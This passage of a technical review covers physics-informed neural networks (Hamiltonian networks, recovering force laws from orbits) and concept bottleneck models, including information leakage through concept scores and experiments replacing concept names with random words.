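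Lemos and colleagues then replaced the pair network with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error to about 1.6%. The masses of the bodies with the least influence on others were still the hardest to estimate, and the correlation between influence and error strengthened from −0.64 to −0.87. Using the correct formula removed the errors that came from the network, but the orbits still contained too little information about the masses of these bodies.

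### Forces that are not equal and opposite

The third law was a safe assumption for planets, but in some systems the forces measured between objects break it. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, filmed 9 to 18 tiny plastic grains floating in an electrically charged gas. The grains repel each other, but ions streaming downwards also leave a wake beneath each grain, and this wake affects grains below it differently from grains above.

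Their model also assumes that forces act between pairs, but it doesn't require the two forces in a pair to be equal. For two nearly identical grains at different heights, one inferred force was about twice the other at the closest distance. When the grains were level, the inferred forces were equal, as theory predicts. This equality is a finding because the model didn't require it. A model with the third law built in could not have represented the unequal forces between grains at different heights.

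The model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the grains' acceleration. Yu and colleagues point out that this only checks the total force, which their model divides into repulsion between grains, drag from the gas and the pull of the surroundings. Errors in these parts could cancel out and leave the total right. So they estimated each grain's mass twice, once from the drag and once from the repulsion, and the two estimates agreed closely.

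They also found that, in most of their experiments, a grain's charge increased with its mass faster than the standard theory allows. To see whether the method had caused this, they ran it on simulated grains that obeyed the theory. It recovered the simulated masses and charges well, so the discrepancy in the real grains is probably genuine, though they could not explain it.

### Networks that conserve energy

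Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built their model around energy instead of force. In a system without friction, physicists can write the total energy as a function H of position q and momentum p, called the Hamiltonian. The slopes of this function determine the motion:

rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p

rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q

For a weight on a spring with position q and momentum p, H = q²/2 + p²/2 in suitable units. Position then changes at the rate p, and momentum changes at the rate −q, which is the force of the spring pulling the weight back.

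A Hamiltonian neural network takes q and p, outputs a single number for H, and calculates the motion from its slopes. As the system moves, H changes at the rate

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This holds for any function the network might learn, so conservation of the learned energy is imposed.

Greydanus and colleagues compared the Hamiltonian network with an ordinary network that output the two rates directly. On three simple tasks, both networks fitted individual data points about equally well. But in long simulations, the ordinary network gradually gained or lost energy and drifted off course, while the Hamiltonian network mostly stayed close to the true path. Energy conservation seemed to explain the difference. One of the tasks used recordings of a real pendulum, which lost a little energy to friction. The Hamiltonian network roughly conserved energy on this task too, and Greydanus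 and colleagues acknowledge this as a basic limitation.

### Testing the assumptions separately

Energy conservation is not the only assumption in these networks. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, identified four:

- The network models rates of change, not the next state.
- Position changes only through velocity, and forces act only on velocity. This is second-order structure.
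- The network conserves the energy function it has learned.
- The motion has Hamiltonian structure, meaning that some function H could generate it.

The baseline, a neural ODE, makes only the assumption about rates of change. The study compared it with Hamiltonian networks on simulated pendulums with several links or springs, over periods 20 times as long as those in training.

Gruver and colleagues first examined energy conservation. The Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion and conserved the true energy better than the neural ODEs did. But when the researchers plotted energy error against prediction error, both kinds of network fell along the same line, so a Hamiltonian network and a neural ODE that predicted equally well also conserved energy about equally well. The energy errors of both grew steadily over time.

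A network that conserves energy by construction conserves the energy function it has learned, so the true energy can still drift. Suppose a puck of mass 1 slides over level, frictionless ice, so that its true energy is p²/2, and a network has learned p²/2 + 0.01q, as if the ice sloped slightly uphill. Training compares only the slopes of the two functions, which differ by just 0.01. If the puck starts at q = 0 with p = 1, its learned energy is 0.5. When it reaches q = 40, the learned energy is still 0.5, but the 0.01q term accounts for 0.4 of it. The true energy, which should have stayed at 0.5, has fallen to 0.1.

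To test Hamiltonian structure, Gruver and colleagues used a mathematical result that lets them impose it without learning an energy function. With one position and one momentum, the motion has Hamiltonian structure exactly when

∂(rate of q)/∂q + ∂(rate of p)/∂p = 0

They trained neural ODEs with a penalty for violating the general version of this condition. The penalty did not really help even at its best setting, and in some cases the networks that came closer to satisfying the condition made worse predictions.

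Second-order structure made much more difference. An ordinary neural ODE has to learn how both position and velocity change. Gruver and colleagues set the rate of change of position equal to the velocity, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. This brought the neural ODE most of the way to the Hamiltonian network's performance. Hamiltonian networks without this structure also did clearly worse than those with it. Many Hamiltonian networks since 2019 have had it because their designers write the energy as kinetic plus potential, p²/2m + V(q), which makes position change at the rate p/m.

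A gap remained for systems described by angles, such as a chain of jointed rods. The energy of such a chain is a fairly compact expression, but the formulas for its acceleration contain many more terms, so a Hamiltonian network has the easier function to learn. For pendulums on springs, described by x and y coordinates, the two functions are about equally complicated, and the gap disappeared.

The pattern did not hold on two further systems, a pendulum near magnets and a spinning rotor, where the plain neural ODE beat both alternatives. On simulated walking robots, which gain energy from motors and lose it on contact with the ground, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs, and neural ODEs with second-order structure did best.

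### Whether conservation helps after all

More recent results suggest that Gruver and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for simple systems. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one of nearly the same size, using the same data and numerical simulation method. The Hamiltonian network's energy drifted 42 times less after about 16 swings of a pendulum, and eight times less after about one and a half revolutions of a planet's orbit. With very little training data, however, the ordinary network fitted the pendulum's motion about twice as well.

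Partway through the pendulum test, at time 10, the two networks predicted the motion with almost the same error, but the ordinary network's energy had drifted more than four times as far. This doesn't fit the rule that energy error depends only on prediction error, although the ordinary network's drift varied widely between training runs. The pendulum's small range of motion may explain the difference. Slight errors in slope add up over a long distance, as they did for the puck, but a pendulum keeps returning to the same positions. After allowing for a constant, Kemunto and colleagues' learned energy stayed within about 0.0002 of the true energy, and the drift levelled off at about that size.

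Neither of the networks Kemunto and colleagues tested had second-order structure built in, and the original 2019 design didn't either, so second-order structure cannot fully explain why Hamiltonian networks succeed. The Hamiltonian form itself helps on these simple systems, though the reason could be conservation or just that the function is easier to learn. Kemunto and colleagues did not test an ordinary network with second-order structure, which might have done as well, and they leave a version with separate kinetic and potential energy to future work.

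Results from other recent studies are mixed. *Symplectic Neural Operators for Learning Infinite Dimensional Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) reports that building in Hamiltonian structure improved long-run stability and energy behaviour in systems that vary continuously across space, but short-run accuracy was only competitive. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) compares its model with two versions in which the Hamiltonian part was replaced, one with a network that kept only the symplectic property (the technical name for Hamiltonian structure) and the other with a black box. Both versions predicted less accurately and were no longer interpretable, so the symplectic property alone was not enough to explain the original model's performance.

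*Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) identifies another source of error, which is that a single network for the whole energy tends to miss fine detail. Because motion depends on the energy's slopes, small omissions cause large errors. Predictions improved with a model that separates kinetic from potential energy and builds both from local functions at several scales. The separation also introduces second-order structure, but how much it contributed can't be determined from the complete design's improvement.

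### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The success of Lemos and colleagues leaves open whether a network needs any of Newton's laws built in. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. They represented orbits as sequences of symbols, and the transformer learned to predict the next symbol. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

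Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict gravitational forces, reasoning that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn to do this from a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they applied symbolic regression to its predicted forces in five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't include distance.

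These formulas are probably not laws that the transformer uses. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, and getting five unrelated formulas suggests that the predicted forces follow no simple law. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a basic prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression then found Newton's law in all five samples. The control had an advantage, since a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit and the transformer could not have inferred it from the motion. But Vafa and colleagues had included two force values from each test system in the transformer's further training, which partly offsets this advantage. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed.

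Vafa and colleagues contrast their transformer's result with that of Lemos and colleagues, whose network had Newton's laws of motion built in. The contrast shows that predicting orbits accurately does not guarantee that a model has learned the force law. It does not show which assumption made the difference, because the transformer was built without pairwise forces or Newton's second and third laws, and it also represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols.

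In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) added assumptions to a transformer one at a time. They first replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers, so that the network did not have to learn which positions are close together. Small errors then built up quickly, so they added noise to the training inputs to make the network correct them. With 100 past positions, the network now predicted orbits well, but in the manner of Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but could read the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9.

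They then limited the network to the two most recent positions. The R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough in Newtonian mechanics because they give a location and a velocity, and the force supplies the acceleration. The restriction therefore imposes much the same second-order structure that Gruver and colleagues found useful. The force values are recovered, although the network may not use them to make its predictions. All the simulated planets orbited the same sun, so the experiment does not test how force depends on mass.

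The network with 100 positions predicted orbits better than the one with two, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that learned ellipses over the one that learned the force.

Researchers can't attribute a model's success to a particular assumption until they have removed the assumptions one at a time. Even then, the order can matter. Liu and colleagues added the limit on past positions last, so they can't tell whether it would have worked without the other changes. Two assumptions may also have the same effect, so removing either one changes nothing but removing both ruins the model. Gruver and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding second-order structure to one kind of network and removing it from another.

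Lemos and colleagues report their assumptions as a set. Removing them one at a time would show which ones the network needed to recover the law of gravity. Without Newton's third law, the network should fail to recover the masses, for the reason given above, but it might still find that the force falls with the square of the distance.

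## Concept bottleneck models and the extra information their concepts carry

Lemos and colleagues did not label the scalars in their network as masses, but the scalars became masses during training. Designers of concept bottleneck models instead name each part first, then train it on labelled examples until it matches its name. A part trained this way can still carry other information, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

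### From a photograph to a species

Researchers built models around named concepts as early as 2009, for tasks such as recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. One of its two tasks uses 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes recorded in the dataset, such as whether a bird's wings are black.

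The model works in two steps:

1. The *concept encoder*, an image-recognition network, takes a photograph and returns a score for each of the 112 concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is an estimate of the probability that the concept is present.
2. The *label predictor* takes these scores and nothing else, and returns a species. For the birds it is a single layer, which gives every concept a weight for every species and adds up the weighted scores.

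If x is the photograph, ĉ the list of scores and ŷ the predicted species, then

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

where g is the encoder and f is the label predictor.

Training uses two measures of error. The concept loss compares the scores with the recorded attributes, and the task loss compares the predicted species with the true one. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of using them:

- In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the recorded attributes from photographs, and the label predictor learns to predict species from the recorded attributes. The label predictor receives the encoder's scores only after training.
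- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores.
- In *joint* training, both learn together by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. The number λ sets the importance of the concepts, and as it approaches 0 the model becomes an ordinary network.

The architecture imposes the concept names and the rule that everything the label predictor receives must pass through 112 numbers. The scores could still have been wrong on new photographs or useless for identifying birds. Only about 3% of the concept predictions were wrong, compared with about 9% when Koh and colleagues tried to extract the same concepts from an ordinary network after training. The independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of the birds, the joint model 19.9% and the ordinary network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can change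 the concepts to improve the species predictions.

The low concept error is weaker evidence than it seems, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. They chose these by majority vote because the original annotations were noisy. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged, even in a photograph where its wings are hidden. An encoder could therefore get every concept right by recognising the species from the shape of its head, so its accuracy does not show that its score for wing colour comes from the wings.

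### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck lets people correct the model halfway through a prediction, which is called a concept intervention. Suppose glare in a photograph leads the encoder to give a crow a low score for black wings. A birdwatcher can change the score to "present", and the label predictor then recalculates the species.

Koh and colleagues simulated the birdwatcher by copying in the recorded attributes. Correcting several groups of attributes improved the species predictions substantially. Their other task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

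One of the X-ray models, a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, behaved differently. Its concepts matched the radiologists' less closely, and its grades became slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its concept scores with the correct values. The label predictor had apparently come to depend on information in the scores other than the concepts they were named for.

### How a score can reveal a species

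For example, suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, the two are equally common, and its only concept is black wings. Both birds have black wings, so the true concept doesn't help to distinguish them. But suppose the encoder gives every crow a score of 0.91 and every raven 0.99. Both scores count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. If the label predictor puts the boundary between the species at 0.95, it also classifies every bird correctly.

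Joint training rewards this arrangement. The usual loss for a correct answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. If every bird scores 0.99 for black wings, the concept loss is 0.010. Lowering the crows to 0.91 raises the average to 0.052, an increase of 0.042. The task loss can then fall from 0.693, the loss for guessing between two species, to almost 0. This reduces the total loss if λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 16. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for their joint model of the birds.

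Suppose a birdwatcher confirms that a crow's wings are black by changing the black-wings score from 0.91 to 1. The new score is correct, but it is above the boundary, so the prediction changes from crow to raven.

Information that a concept's predicted value carries beyond the concept itself is called leakage. The formal definition uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. There is *task leakage* when

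I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted value of a concept, C is its true value and Y is the label. In words, the prediction is more informative about the label than the true concept is. In the example, the true concept leaves all the uncertainty about the species, so I(C;Y) is 0. The score removes all of it, so I(Ĉ;Y) is 1 bit, the amount of information in one fair coin toss. Researchers also speak of *interconcept leakage*, as when the score for wing colour reveals more about the beak than real wing colour would.

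Leakage can also occur in sequential training, where the encoder learns nothing from the species labels directly. If ravens' wings are easier to see in photographs, ravens will still get higher concept scores, and the label predictor can learn to use the difference.

### The first signs of trouble

Two papers raised the problem in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues highlighted the parts of an image on which a prediction depends and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concept scores are continuous, a label predictor can exploit information they carry about the label or other concepts.

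Rounding the scores to yes or no would fix the example with crows and ravens, but Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that Mahinpei's group still found some leakage, though less, in rounded concepts. Consistent mistakes could be one cause. If an encoder wrongly marks every raven as lacking black wings, the mistake identifies the ravens. A label predictor can learn to use this mistake if it is trained on the encoder's output, but not if it is trained on the true attributes. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore recommended combining rounded concepts with independent training, although this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

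Raman and colleagues later found, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), that a concept's score may not come from the part of the image that shows the concept. A score for wing colour, for example, might depend on something other than the wings. This is a different fault from leakage, although the two can occur together. A score could come entirely from the bird's head and still contain no more information about the species than wing colour does. When labels are set by majority vote, encoders probably also use parts of the bird other than the one the concept describes.

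An experiment in the original study suggests a similar problem with backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. The bottleneck models probably did better because several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds during training. But their error was still about twice as high as on the original photographs, and their share of wrong concepts also doubled, to about 7%.

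### Measuring the extra information

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, as Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) showed in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They trained two models on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the first model remained just as accurate, but the second scored 67 percentage points below a label predictor trained on the true concepts.

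To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues subtract I(C;Y) from I(Ĉ;Y) for each concept, divide the result by the total uncertainty about the label, count negative values as 0, and average over the concepts. They compared this score with the accuracy that models lost under interventions, using artificial data, the bird photographs and images of skin lesions. The correlation was 0.72 for the birds and ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 overall. An older measure did worse on nearly every dataset and had no correlation on the skin lesions. Accuracy loss is an imperfect benchmark for leakage, however. Parisini and colleagues point out that a loss always indicates leakage, but a gain does not rule it out.

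Increasing λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. For example, if the label depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present, a weighted sum of the two concepts cannot represent the rule, so training stores the missing information in the concept scores. Choosing a weighted sum because it is easy to read can therefore make the concepts harder to interpret.

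Comparing I(Ĉ;Y) with I(C;Y) can miss leakage. A score that predicts its concept badly loses information about the label, and this loss can hide extra information that the score carries. Makonnen and colleagues instead estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information about the label that the scores add to the true concepts. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. They estimate leakage by how much better the second classifier predicts the label.

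They tested this on artificial data, setting the leakage by hand at 30 levels. The estimates followed the true amount in nearly all set-ups, but how closely depended on the type of classifier, so a measured leakage partly reflects the classifier used to estimate it. Random forests often produced negative estimates, although a quantity of information cannot be negative.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested for leakage by predicting the label from only the concepts least correlated with it, first using the concepts' true values and then the model's scores. If the scores predict the label better, they must contain extra information about it. Adding one concept at a time and averaging the differences gives a leakage measure between 0, for no leakage, and 1. A standard concept bottleneck model got 0.10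 on the birds, 0.18 on generated images of 3D objects and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities, where the label was the person's recorded gender. The concepts "big lips" and "bald" seemed to contribute most of the leakage in the celebrity model.

The same study tested models that get their concept labels from AI systems trained on images and text, which saves the cost of human annotation. On the 3D objects, one such model scored 0.96 out of 1 for its final predictions but 0.31 for its concepts. The standard model scored 0.99 on both. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence of accurate concepts, and Debole and colleagues suspect that a long enough list of concepts can support good predictions even if the concepts are random.

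### Predicting shape from colour and size

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the concept loss, which penalises a score for failing to predict its concept but not for encoding other information. In principle, one score could encode the whole image.

Their clearest demonstration also uses generated 3D objects. The label was the object's shape, one of four, and the only concepts were its colour and size. Colour and size contain almost no information about shape in this dataset, yet a standard concept bottleneck model predicted the shape with 100% accuracy. Anyone who assumed that the concepts carried only the information they were named for would conclude that an object's shape depends on its colour and size.

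Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty that pushes all examples with the same concept value towards the same score. In the example with crows and ravens, this would pull the scores of 0.91 and 0.99 together. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on the shapes fell to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so nearly all of the standard model's success had come from leakage.

The same penalty had a much smaller effect on bird classification. With 12 of 27 groups of attributes as concepts, it reduced species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. It didn't remove all the extra information, so leakage may account for more than the 4.1-point drop in species accuracy. Still, the true attributes are much more informative about a bird's species than colour and size are about an object's shape. How far a reader can trust the names in a bottleneck depends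 heavily on whether the concepts suit the task.

### The case for allowing some leakage

If the concepts contain too little information to predict the label, a model can only be accurate by getting information from somewhere else. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are usually incomplete in this way, because annotating every image with every relevant concept is expensive and designers can't foresee all the concepts a task will require. For example, a list that includes fur and stripes but not scales is not enough to recognise reptiles. Formally, a list is complete if I(Y;X|C) is close to 0, meaning that the image X adds almost no information about the label Y once the concepts C are known.

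Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people will not accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, and concludes that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. On this view, leakage is *benign* if the model's internal representation contains the information missing from the concept list, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part that an intervention changes.

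To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third loss to training, the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. The model then has to make good use of supplied concept values. It could also store its own copy of each concept elsewhere, but Espinosa Zarlenga suspects that networks don't because using the supplied value is simpler.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model added 500 unnamed units, which could carry any useful information, to the same 22 named ones. Trained with the extra loss, it identified 73.3%. It predicted the named concepts about as well as the independent model, and it became more accurate when the researcher supplied the true values of those concepts.

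The extra loss was essential to this result, because a hybrid model trained without it hardly responded to interventions. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a channel around the bottleneck might carry the concepts themselves, in which case correcting a named score would have little effect. With the extra loss, several other leaky designs also began to respond to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern on four more tasks, including one that involved identifying animals from only nine of 85 available attributes.

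Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in each label predictor for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared about 4.5. A hybrid model trained without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

These experiments are good evidence that a leaky model can be useful and can respond properly to corrections. They are weaker evidence that people can understand its predictions. Readers can't tell from the five largest weights how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together, and the accuracy gap of 26 percentage points suggests that they contribute a great deal. The experiments also give little new evidence that the model's parts correspond to real features of birds. The only direct evidence is the accuracy of the named concepts, which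 was practically the same with and without leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the named concepts only partly explain a leaky model's predictions, but replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. This doesn't seem right, because if a label predictor receives only yes-or-no values for the named concepts, those values fully explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. In that case, the incomplete list leaves only the bird's actual species unexplained.

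Another complaint in the paper is that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without giving a testable definition of the word. Parisini and colleagues do define interpretability, as people's ability to trace a model's output to the values of meaningful concepts. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts do not cover, so the model may store signs of spread in its score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score would also erase those signs, which could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the correction.

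A hybrid model could avoid this problem by keeping the signs of spread in its unnamed units, where the correction wouldn't change them, but the doctor still couldn't see them. That may be acceptable to a doctor who mainly wants accurate recommendations and a way to correct obvious mistakes, but not to one who has to check the reasons for each recommendation.

### What a concept intervention tests

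Both sides of this dispute rely on interventions, but correcting a concept can improve a prediction for more than one reason. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects one of the lists. On the birds dataset and one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues found that the list for the correct answer contained more information about the label than the other list. Correcting a concept could therefore improve the prediction by giving the label predictor more information about the label, regardless of what the concept means. They did not find this effect on three other datasets.

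Another difficulty is that the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same recorded attributes, so someone who supplies those attributes also supplies part of the answer. Koh and colleagues describe their results on the birds as optimistic, partly for this reason.

Even without these complications, a concept intervention acts on the model rather than the bird, just as setting the asthma term to zero acts on the pneumonia model rather than patients. If changing a crow's score for black wings to "absent" changes the predicted species, the label predictor uses that score. If correcting concept scores also improves accuracy on new photographs, that is some evidence that attributes and species are related in the data in roughly the way the label predictor learned.

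Wing colour is evidence of a bird's species, but neither result means that it affects the species. A crow has black wings because it is a crow. Bleaching them would not change its species, although a photograph of the bleached bird might well mislead the model. Koh and colleagues make the same point about swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong value for swelling can improve the prediction.

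The concepts in the knee X-rays are more closely connected to the label, because radiologists use them to decide the grade. If a bone spur disappeared from an X-ray, the correct grade might change, but only because of how doctors define the grade. To find out whether removing the spur would help the patient, researchers would have to study patients who had spurs removed.

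## Concept models that work equally well with meaningless words

Human annotation of concepts is expensive, so many recent designs, including some that Debole and colleagues tested, use a language model to propose the concept names and a vision-language model to score each image against each name. This automation makes it easy for researchers to run a randomised control for the names by replacing them all with nonsense, retraining the model and comparing the results. Several designs have worked just as well with the nonsense names.

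### Scoring images against words

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features would help to distinguish each class in a photograph. They then used CLIP to score photographs against these features, which serve as the model's concepts. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. CLIP's developers trained both on images paired with text, so that matching images and text get similar lists. The score for a concept is the cosine similarity between its list and the photograph's, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A linear layer then predicts the class from the scores.

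These scores can be more useful than human labels. With the same 312 bird attributes, a classifier identified 52.6% of the birds from CLIP's scores and 47.4% from people's yes-or-no labels. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the human labels. Leakage could also explain it, since a CLIP score is a continuous number computed from the whole photograph.

Yan and colleagues then replaced GPT-3's descriptions with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the model identified birds as accurately using the random phrases as it did using the descriptions. Halving the number of random phrases made little difference, but with 64 the accuracy fell sharply. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did worse than random ones when there were many of them and better when there were few. These phrases describe birds, but they are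 so alike that hundreds of them add little information. Random words are varied enough to capture many aspects of an image.

### Two layers that multiply into one

CLIP's lists have 512 numbers, and random words did as well as real ones when there were also 512 concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain the underlying problem, which affects several influential designs. They trained models on ImageNet100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, with different lists of concepts. GPT-3 wrote one list from the class names. Another came from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and included "mancipatio", "magistrate" and "obvious". A third consisted of 2,500 random strings such as "gsankm" and "qkfns". Models with only linear layers after the image network passed 85% accuracy even with the Roman-law terms and the random strings.

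In these models, an image network first summarises a photograph as a list of features, f. A linear layer, written as the matrix W_c, turns the features into concept scores. A second linear layer, W_f, turns those into a score for each label:

label scores = W_f (W_c f) = (W_f W_c) f

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix that acts on the features, so the model is just a linear classifier of the features. With enough concepts, training can make that product equal to *any* linear classifier, almost regardless of what W_c contains.

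Suppose there are only two features, f₁ and f₂, and the best linear classifier calls a bird a crow when 3f₁ + f₂ is greater than 2. One model has the concepts "gsankm" and "qkfns", which happen to have these scores:

gsankm = f₁ + f₂

qkfns = f₁ + 2f₂

Giving the first concept a weight of 5 and the second a weight of −2 reproduces the best classifier exactly. In matrix form, with a semicolon between rows:

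(5, −2) × [1, 1; 1, 2] = (3, 1)

Another model has the concepts "black wings", with a score of 2f₁ + f₂, and "thick beak", with a score of f₁. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same classifier:

(1, 1) × [2, 1; 1, 0] = (3, 1)

The first model treats "gsankm" as evidence for a crow and "qkfns" as evidence against, while the second has a sensible explanation, that black wings and a thick beak both suggest a crow. The two models make the same prediction for every possible photograph, so accuracy can't favour one explanation over the other.

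The names start to matter when there are fewer concepts than features. Suppose the first model keeps only "gsankm". Its label layer can then only multiply f₁ + f₂ by some number. Photographs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1 on this concept, so the model can't distinguish them, although the best classifier scores them 3 and 1 and labels only the first a crow. A model with only "black wings" scores them 2 and 1, so it can still distinguish them.

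A model can reproduce every linear classifier only if it has at least as many independent concepts as features, where independent means that none is a weighted sum of the others. ResNet-50, the image network in the ImageNet100 experiments, produces 2,048 features, fewer than the 2,500 random strings. A model with somewhat fewer concepts than features may lose little accuracy, as Yan and colleagues found with 256 random phrases, probably because image features overlap and not all of them matter for the task.

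### A repair and what it measures

Tapli and colleagues tried to make the names matter by changing the concept encoder. They split its single linear layer into two and put a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder learns to match the scores from a vision-language model, and the label layer then learns to predict classes from the encoder's output.

This change reduced accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the label layer to imitate a linear classifier that uses the image features directly recovered some of the loss, raising accuracy to about 85.5%. When random strings replaced the relevant concepts, accuracy varied much more between training runs and fell by roughly 25 percentage points to about 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

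The repair doesn't fully remove the collapse. The second layer of the encoder is linear and so is the label layer, so those two still multiply into one matrix:

label scores = W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁ f) = (W_f W₂) ReLU(W₁ f)

With enough concepts, the label layer can still build any linear classifier of the units after the ReLU, but the names now matter because they determine what those units learn. Units trained to predict scores for "bushy tail" and "pointed ears" will probably retain a good deal of information about animals, but they may lose much of it if they are trained to predict scores for random strings instead.

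The 25-point drop shows that a network can learn more about the classes from scores for relevant names. This is some evidence that the names matter, but it does not show that the score for "bushy tail" responds to tails. GPT-3 wrote the relevant concepts from the class names, so a score could simply reflect how fox-like the whole photograph is. Such a score would be easy to predict and useful for classification, but its name would be misleading.

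Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. They convert each image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and at most about 4.61 when all 100 are equal. With SAIL, the vision-language model in their main experiments, the entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman-law terms. With CLIP, both were about 4.48. On the bird photographs, CLIP's entropy was slightly lower for Roman-law terms (4.42) than for the birds' own attributes (4.46). Low entropy therefore seems to be an unreliable sign of relevance, at least with CLIP.

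### One or two random words

Another possible remedy is to let each prediction depend on only a few concepts, so that the label layer can't combine hundreds of arbitrary scores into a good classifier. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was enough for VLG-CBM, a 2024 design.

They counted the concepts a prediction uses by multiplying each concept's score by its weight, ignoring signs, and finding how many of the largest results make up 95% of the total. They then replaced VLG-CBM's bird concepts with phrases made from random dictionary words, such as "bird pizza". The model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network, about 77% on 200 species, while using an average of 1.5 concepts per prediction. The multiplication of linear layers can't explain this, because so few concepts can't reproduce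 a classifier that depends on hundreds of features.

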